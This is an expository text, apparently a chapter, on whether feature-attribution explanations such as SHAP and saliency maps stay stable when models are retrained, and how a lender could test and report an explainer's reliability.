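In a linear model, weight decay can help with duplicate features too. Weights of 0.20 and 0 on the two income figures give a penalty of $0.04\gamma$, while weights of 0.10 and 0.10 give only $0.02\gamma$ and nearly the same predictions. The penalty therefore favours an equal split, so the weight no longer falls on the tax figure in one run and the bank figure in another. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, as in lasso, would be the same in both cases, so it would not favour an equal split. Caraker and colleagues point out that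 lasso tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others.

### Weight decay, smoother activations and fine-tuning

Meyer and colleagues tested these predictions by retraining networks from scratch on the life-expectancy data. ReLU, the usual activation function, has a sharp corner at zero. They compared it with softplus, which replaces the corner with a curve:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

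A smaller $\beta$ gives a smoother curve. The softplus networks in the table used a weight decay of 0.001, and the agreement scores are for top-3 lists of input gradients.

| Network | Average change in gradients | Sign agreement | Same signed list | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 0.295 | 0.63 | 19% | 93.7% |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.64 | 18% | 93.7% |
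| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 30% | 92.5% |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.102 | 0.72 | 29% | 93.2% |
| Softplus, $\beta = 5$ | 0.076 | 0.77 | 39% | 92.6% |

Smaller gradients probably account for most of the drop from 0.295 to 0.003. The share of matching top-3 lists rose only from 19% to 30%, but nearly all the lists would have matched if the gradients had kept their size and become a hundred times more alike.

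The changes in the weights support this reading. When weight decay rose from 0.001 to 0.01, the average change in the weights roughly halved, from 3.50 to 1.79, while the change in the gradients fell to a fiftieth of its previous size. A classifier can keep its accuracy as its gradients shrink, because accuracy depends only on which side of the cutoff each case falls on.

With a smoother activation ($\beta = 5$), 39% of the signed lists matched, against 30% with the strongest weight decay, even though the gradients changed about 25 times as much. A lender comparing the two remedies by the change in gradients alone would choose weight decay, which preserved fewer lists. Most lists still changed with the smoother activation, and accuracy after retraining was about one percentage point lower than with ReLU and the same weight decay.

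The remedies helped some explainers more than others. Sign agreement for SHAP rose from 0.52 without weight decay to 0.67 with the strongest weight decay, while SmoothGrad's stayed at about 0.95 at every setting.

Meyer and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning the old model instead of retraining from scratch, although in their life-expectancy experiments this made only a small difference to the gradients. The comparison isn't exact, because the model they fine-tuned had already trained for 4,000 epochs, while the retrained models had only 80.

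The theory doesn't apply to decision trees, but Meyer and colleagues tested them as well. Random forests, which average many trees, had much more stable explanations than single trees. Making the trees shallower made explanations more stable only in some cases.

### Reducing noise from the explainer

The lender can reduce the explainer's noise without training another model. SHAP averages over background rows, so using four times as many rows roughly halves the noise from choosing them. When Hwang and colleagues increased the background from 100 to 1,600 rows for a neural network on the Give Me Some Credit data, the share of comparisons in which repeated runs gave different top-3 lists fell from 49% to 19%.

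That improvement requires about 16 times as many model evaluations, because it uses 16 times as many rows. At the speed Hwang and colleagues reported for 100 rows, explaining one loan record would take about two and a half minutes.

Using more background rows removes only one source of noise. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows reduced the disagreement to about 0%. On German Credit, about 9% to 13% of comparisons for most sampling methods still crossed the threshold with the full background, because Kernel SHAP was also sampling subsets of features. The lender would also have to sample more subsets.

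Choosing the background rows more carefully sometimes makes explanations steadier. Compress Then Explain picks rows that together represent the training data well. With 100 rows on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it reduced how often two runs named different top features from 42.9% to 32.0%. It did slightly worse than random sampling on German Credit and diabetes, where random rows already gave the same top feature about 95% of the time.

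Another method, K-means, replaces the training data with a small number of typical profiles. Hwang and colleagues found that it made repeated runs much more alike, but the resulting explanations could differ from those that used the full training data as the background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top-3 lists crossed their threshold for disagreement with the full-data lists in 89% of comparisons when the background came from K-means, and in 6% when it came from random rows.

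Explanations that use k-means are steady, but they measure something slightly different because they compare the applicant with a few typical profiles instead of with the actual range of applicants.

Reducing noise won't help much if the model is the main source of change. Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network 20 times on the breast cancer data, using a different background each time. With 50 background rows, 11% of feature pairs changed order often enough to count as unstable, and with 200 rows, 4% did. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of pairs were unstable. These rankings average over many patients, which cancels out much of the noise, so explanations for a single patient would be noisier.

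### Which remedy to try first

It makes sense to start with the remedies that leave the deployed model unchanged:

1. **Rerun the explainer on the current model.** If the top features change, increase the background sample and the number of feature subsets until they settle. Check the result against a run with a much larger background, since a method can be steady and still be far from it.
2. **Look for groups of correlated features.** Add up the SHAP scores of features that measure the same thing, or remove duplicates at the next update.
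3. **Adjust the next update.** Fine-tune if possible, and try a smoother activation function and as much weight decay as accuracy allows. Judge the effect by the lists that applicants see, not by distance alone.
4. **Train about five models with different seeds.** Report features as tied if the models disagree about their order. Five models can reveal large disagreements, but the lender will need more to separate features of similar importance.
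5. **Deploy an ensemble.** This is the most expensive option, but it makes sense if applicants need a definite order and the reasons still change too often. The explanation then describes the model that actually makes the decision.

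## What stability does and does not show about an explainer

A smoother network or an ensemble can make a lender's explanations steadier, but steadier explanations aren't necessarily more accurate. The number of an applicant's ten listed reasons that survive an update depends on the predictor as well as the explainer, so neither nine surviving reasons nor one is enough to establish whether the explainer deserves trust.

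### Four possible outcomes

In the table, "reasoning" means how the predictor's output responds to an applicant's features.

| | Explanation stayed the same | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning stayed the same** | Correct, but an explainer that ignored the predictor would do equally well | The explainer is noisy or oversensitive, or the features were almost tied |
| **Reasoning changed** | The explainer missed the change | Correct if the new explanation fits the new predictor, but random explanations would change too |

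The overlap between two top-k lists shows whether the explanation changed, but not whether the model's reasoning did. A lender that measures only overlap therefore can't tell whether the explainer succeeded or failed, either when the explanation changes or when it stays the same.

Very high overlap can even be evidence against an explainer. Suppose an update changes the main reason for half the applicants. A good explainer names the same main reason as before for 95% of the unaffected applicants and, by mistake, for 10% of the others:

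$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.525$$

An explainer that gives "income" as the main reason for every applicant will keep the same reason for 100% of them when the predictor is retrained. An explainer that picks one of 20 features at random will keep the same reason for only about 5%. If the lender finds that nobody's main reason changed, the constant explainer is more likely than the random one. High overlap is good evidence that explanations aren't random, but it doesn't show that they depend on the predictor.

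### Perfect scores for a useless explainer

Sengupta and colleagues demonstrate the problem with their own reliability index. It converts the average distance $\Delta$ between explanations before and after a small change into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

The change can be noise in the input, a step forward in time or a new version of the model. A constant explainer has $\Delta = 0$ in all three cases, so it gets the maximum score of 1.

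The researchers also measured usefulness by training a simple model on the features each explainer ranked highest. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that this model accounts for.

| Explainer | Reliability over time | Usefulness ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Depends only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Same average attribution for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
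| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The more reliable explainers were less useful. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. Their table supports the claim that reliability is not sufficient, but not that it is necessary, since the most useful explainer had a reliability of 0.21.

Another of their comparisons is more favourable to stability. It scores seven methods, including a random one, on their reliability across model versions, using synthetic data, and on their usefulness for forecasting electricity demand. The methods rank in the same order on both. Integrated Gradients came first (0.98 for reliability and 0.72 for usefulness) and the random method last (0.68 and 0.10). So among explainers that people might use, stability could help identify the more useful ones, although seven methods are few and the two scores come from different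 data.

The paper's main ranking of explainers is weak evidence. It reports an impossible negative drift for SHAP and a drift of zero "by construction" for MCIR, a method the paper presents favourably, and its entries for two other methods are not measured drifts. The argument about the constant explainer follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on these numbers.

### Destroying what the predictor has learned

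One way to catch an explainer that ignores the predictor is to scramble the predictor and see whether the explanations change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two tests of this kind for image classifiers:

- **Random weights.** Replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compare the explanations at each stage with the originals.
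- **Random labels.** Shuffle the labels of the training images and train a network until it has memorised them. Compare its explanations with those for a network that learned the true labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which makes a coarse heat map from the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed. It works like a plain gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model at all. Such maps would score very well in a retraining comparison.

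The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. After the researchers randomised the top layers, the maps still looked like the original image, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. But when the ranking took the scores' signs into account, the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images affected these tests' results for Guided Backpropagation. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map that highlights the digit could be right for both a trained and an untrained network. The two maps would then be similar even if the explainer worked correctly.

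Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of an image than an untrained one. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. Plain gradients did the same, so both methods passed the test of whether an explanation depends on the model. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explainer must meet this requirement, but they doubt that it is strong enough to separate good explainers from bad ones.

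Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that an explainer that returned pure noise would pass easily. With the constants given earlier, two uncorrelated maps with the same average score and variances of 1 have a structural similarity of only about 0.015. Gradients of deep networks are also rather noisy, which may help explain their good results.

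The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. Suppose the first layer of the lender's network ignores an applicant's postcode. No change to the later layers can make the postcode matter, so a faithful explainer gives it a score of zero both before and after they are randomised. Binder and colleagues saw this in an image network, where lake surfaces and grass stayed irrelevant after they randomised all the layers above the twelfth. Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer, so randomising that layer may barely change the output, in which case the explanation shouldn't change much either.

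The rankings from the two tests also conflicted. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients when Binder and colleagues randomised the weights, but better when they covered parts of the image and checked whether the prediction changed most where the explainer had given the highest scores.

Other researchers have adjusted the test or its interpretation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that results also depend on how the new random weights are drawn. *Unifying VXAI* describes a 2024 revision by Hedström and colleagues that averages over noisy copies of each input to make the comparison more stable. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Randomising the weights takes little computation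 and can still detect an explainer that hardly depends on the predictor, but it is a poor way to rank the explainers that pass.

### When an explanation should change

Daroya and colleagues build the need for change into their metric, COSE. They use checkpoints from ordinary training, because they doubt that anyone can predict how explanations should respond to artificially scrambled weights. COSE combines two scores:

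$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2sc}{s + c}$$

Consistency, $c$, is the average similarity of the maps when a change to the image, such as a flip or a blur, leaves the predicted class the same. Sensitivity, $s$, is the average difference between maps when the predicted class changes because of a change to the image or further training. A uniform grey map has perfect consistency but no sensitivity, so its COSE is 0. A map of pure noise has high sensitivity but almost no consistency, so its COSE is also close to 0.

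GradCAM had the highest average COSE of the seven methods, at 64.7%. SmoothGrad came fifth with 57.9%, although it gave by far the steadiest explanations when Meyer and colleagues retrained models on altered data. The two studies used different kinds of data, but the contrast is a reason not to choose an explainer by stability alone.

COSE tests model changes only in cases where the predicted class changes, so it misses the lender's problem, which is a changed reason for an unchanged refusal. It can also be too strict. Suppose an update raises every applicant's refusal probability by 0.05. Someone at 0.48 moves to 0.53, and the lender now refuses them. The shift leaves their input gradients unchanged, and their SHAP scores also stay the same because the average output rises by 0.05 too. The explanation is correct both times, but COSE would count the lack of change as a failure.

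Explanations can also change for good reason when accuracy doesn't. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained 1,000 logistic regressions on each of ten splits of a breast cancer data set, varying only the strength of the penalty on large weights. Average accuracy was between 95.6% and 97.6% on every split, but the models' SHAP explanations fell into two groups on each split. One group put more emphasis on the size of the tumour's cells, and the other on their shape and variability. When the penalty was fixed, the explanations formed only one group.

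The difference in explanations is not a flaw in SHAP, because linear models with different weights should get different explanations. The models' predictions differed too. On one split, two representative models gave probabilities of cancer that differed by more than 0.1 for 76 of about 171 test patients. For one patient, the probabilities were 0.72 and 0.04.

The number of groups is less certain than the variation. Before clustering, EvoXplain subtracts the average from each explanation and scales the result to a standard length. If the explanations were spread evenly along a straight line, this step would move all those on one side of the average to one point and all those on the other side to the opposite point. The real explanations lie along a curve, but the step probably has some of the same effect on them. The two groups could therefore be halves of one continuous range.

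In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared the SHAP explanations of four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 data sets, using only instances that all five models put in the same class. The rank correlation between two models' explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

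This gap arises because a linear model's SHAP score for income depends only on the applicant's income, while a tree-based model's score can also depend on other features. For example, a tree-based model can learn that a low income matters more for people with heavy debts, and its score for income then depends on the debts too. In the study's criminal justice example, two models rated the same defendant as high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions in one and age in the other.

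The trees and the logistic regression could count as making the same prediction even if one gave a refusal probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99. Part of the difference between their explanations may also come from the explainers, because the study used exact SHAP for the trees and a sampling version for the logistic regression.

Thackshanaramana also claims to have ruled out training randomness. In a controlled test, boosted-tree models with different seeds had identical explanations. But the default settings involve no random sampling, so a new seed probably produced the same model. By contrast, 34.4% of comparisons between two neural networks fell below the 0.5 threshold.

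If retraining produces a model whose correct explanation differs from the original's, an explainer that gives the same explanation for both is wrong about at least one of them. Caraker and colleagues' impossibility proof uses this argument.

### People who need lasting reasons

Knowing whether the explainer was unreliable or the lender's model really changed does not help an applicant who spent a year raising their salary and now learns that their credit score matters more.

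This is a strong reason to measure the stability of the whole system of predictor, explainer and update policy, but not to prefer the most stable explainer, whose explanations might consistently direct applicants toward the wrong goal. The lender has to make the basis for the model's decisions more stable or warn applicants that it may change.

How much stability people need depends on how they use the explanation. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who acts on each listed feature and so needs all of them to be right, with a scientist looking for new protein interactions, who can discard false leads. The scientist might even welcome a second model that yields a different explanation, since it suggests more hypotheses to test.

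For applicants, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score. It is the average rank correlation between the explanations from $m$ models that make the same prediction:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} r_s\big(E(f_i, x),\, E(f_j, x)\big)$$

When four models gave a score above 0.7, their explanation agreed with a fifth model's in 89% of cases, compared with 34% when the score was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana recommends disclosing uncertainty for scores from 0.5 to 0.7. Below 0.5, one model's explanation should not be presented as definitive.

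These cutoffs are rules of thumb from one set of experiments. An explainer that always gives the same explanation would again score 1, so the lender first needs evidence that its explainer describes the predictor at all.

### What the drug-response scores could mean

In the drug-response test by Li and colleagues, ExplaiNE's overlap of 1.058 could reflect a fragile explainer or real changes in the effects of individual links. Their explanation for ExplaiNE's weaker accuracy, that removing one edge has little effect on a prediction, suggests that both could be partly true. Suppose a hundred links each change the predicted probability by between 0.0010 and 0.0012. If another 1,000 epochs shift each effect up or down by 0.0001, most of the top ten could be new. The new ranking would reflect real changes, but no single link would affect the prediction enough to belong in an explanation.

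The scores above 8 for CETExplainer and GNNExplainer are also ambiguous, because the graph is the same at both training lengths. A two-layer network can't use edges more than two steps away, and an edge from a node with few neighbours usually carries more weight whatever the network has learned. The graph alone could therefore make the lists similar, even if training had changed the network a great deal.

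CETExplainer's preset weights for edge types are also the same at both lengths, and they clearly affect its lists. Edges that record sensitivity to a drug made up 11% of CETExplainer's top-ten lists, compared with 2% of GNNExplainer's. That is only about one extra edge per list, so this shift alone can't account for an overlap above 8.

One of the paper's examples shows that stability is a poor guide to quality. For a prediction that the cell line SKMEL30 is sensitive to the drug mitomycin C, CETExplainer and ExplaiNE each listed four edges that match the biological reference. GNNExplainer, despite its high stability, listed no matching edges. The reference comes from known drug responses, so even this comparison tests the explanations against biology rather than against the predictor.

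Four controls would narrow down the possibilities.

Besides comparing the two predictors' outputs, Li and colleagues could weaken each candidate edge slightly and measure the effect on both predictors directly. ExplaiNE was right if the ranking of these effects changed as much as its lists did, and is fragile if the ranking stayed about the same.

If two runs of a mask-based explainer on the same predictor, with different starting masks, produce explanations that share only eight edges, we can't expect explanations from before and after further training to share more than eight.

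The researchers could explain the same edges for an untrained predictor with the same graph and architecture but random weights throughout. Suppose GNNExplainer's lists for the two trained predictors share eight edges, and each shares seven with the list for the untrained one. Most of the explainer's stability would then come from the graph or the search procedure. If the overlap with the untrained predictor's list were instead close to chance, the shared edges would reflect something learned in training.

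The most informative control is a model whose predictions the researcher already knows how to explain. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained such models on photographs of birds in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They assigned the labels at random, so nothing in the original photographs predicted them. Then they altered every photograph that had a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network could beat guessing only by using the alteration, and about 70 of their 100 networks reached more than 95% accuracy.

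Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the attribution that fell on the region $F$ where the alteration could appear:

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. For these networks the share should be close to 100%. None of the five explainers achieved that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. Random scores would have averaged about 40%.

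They also tracked the share during training. As accuracy rose, the networks must have relied increasingly on the alteration. SHAP's attribution to watermarks rose most clearly, while the trend was weak or noisy for most other combinations of explainer and alteration. An explainer whose maps barely change during such a run is missing the most important thing the network learned, even though it may look stable.

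Li and colleagues could add an invented drug and a marker node to the drug-response graph. They would link the marker to a random half of the cell lines and label only those cell lines as sensitive to the drug. Once the predictor had learned this rule, links to the marker should rank near the top of the explanations.

### A procedure for judging an explainer

Someone who has to approve an explainer can put these checks in order, so that each result helps to interpret the next.

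1. **Explain the same predictor several times.** If the lists differ, reduce the noise or stop reporting an order. Otherwise it will be hard to interpret any later comparison.
2. **Test the explainer on a planted cause.** The lender could add a meaningless column to a copy of its data, make refusals depend on it, and train a predictor. The explainer should rank the column first. Then the lender can move the cause to another column and retrain, and the explanation should change accordingly.
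3. **Explain an untrained predictor.** If its lists overlap with those of the trained predictor about as much as two trained predictors' lists do, stability says little about this explainer.
4. **Measure how much the real predictor changed.** Compare the old and new outputs for the probe set and for altered copies of it. For example, replacing an applicant's income with a typical value might lower the refusal probability by 0.30 before the update and by 0.10 after it. Income now matters less, and the explanation should reflect that.
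5. **Compare the explanations.** Correct the overlap for chance, and look at the instances where the predictor changed most and least.
6. **Train several more models if people will act on the reasons later.** Report only the reasons that most of them share.

The planted cause is the most serious check to skip, because it is the only one on this list with a known right answer. An easier check, which *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* calls a white-box check, is to apply the explainer to a simple model with readable workings, such as a linear one, and compare the explanation with the model's weights. An explainer can pass on a simple model and fail on a complicated one, so this can't replace a test on the kind of network the lender uses.

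The table suggests wording for a report to users or auditors. The last four rows assume that the explainer passed the first three checks.

| Result | Wording it justifies |
|---|---|
| Repeated runs on one predictor disagree | "The order of these reasons varies each time we run the method, so we don't report it." |
| The explainer misses a planted cause | "The method failed to find a factor that we know a test model used. We don't rely on it." |
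| Trained and untrained predictors get similar lists | "The explanations were stable, but this is not evidence that they describe the model." |
| Predictor hardly changed, explanations overlap | "In this update, the main reasons for these decisions stayed the same." |
| Predictor hardly changed, explanations differ | "The explanations changed more than the model did. Some of the listed factors may be nearly tied." |
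| Predictor changed, explanations overlap | "The method did not register a change that we measured in the model." |
| Predictor changed, explanations differ in the way the measurements predict | "The update changed the main reason for 12% of applicants whose decision stayed the same." |

The 12% is a placeholder for the lender's own figure. An auditor also needs to know how many training runs the result covers, since a comparison of two versions gives no information about a third. An applicant needs something shorter: "This was the main reason under the model we used for your decision. It may change when we update the model."
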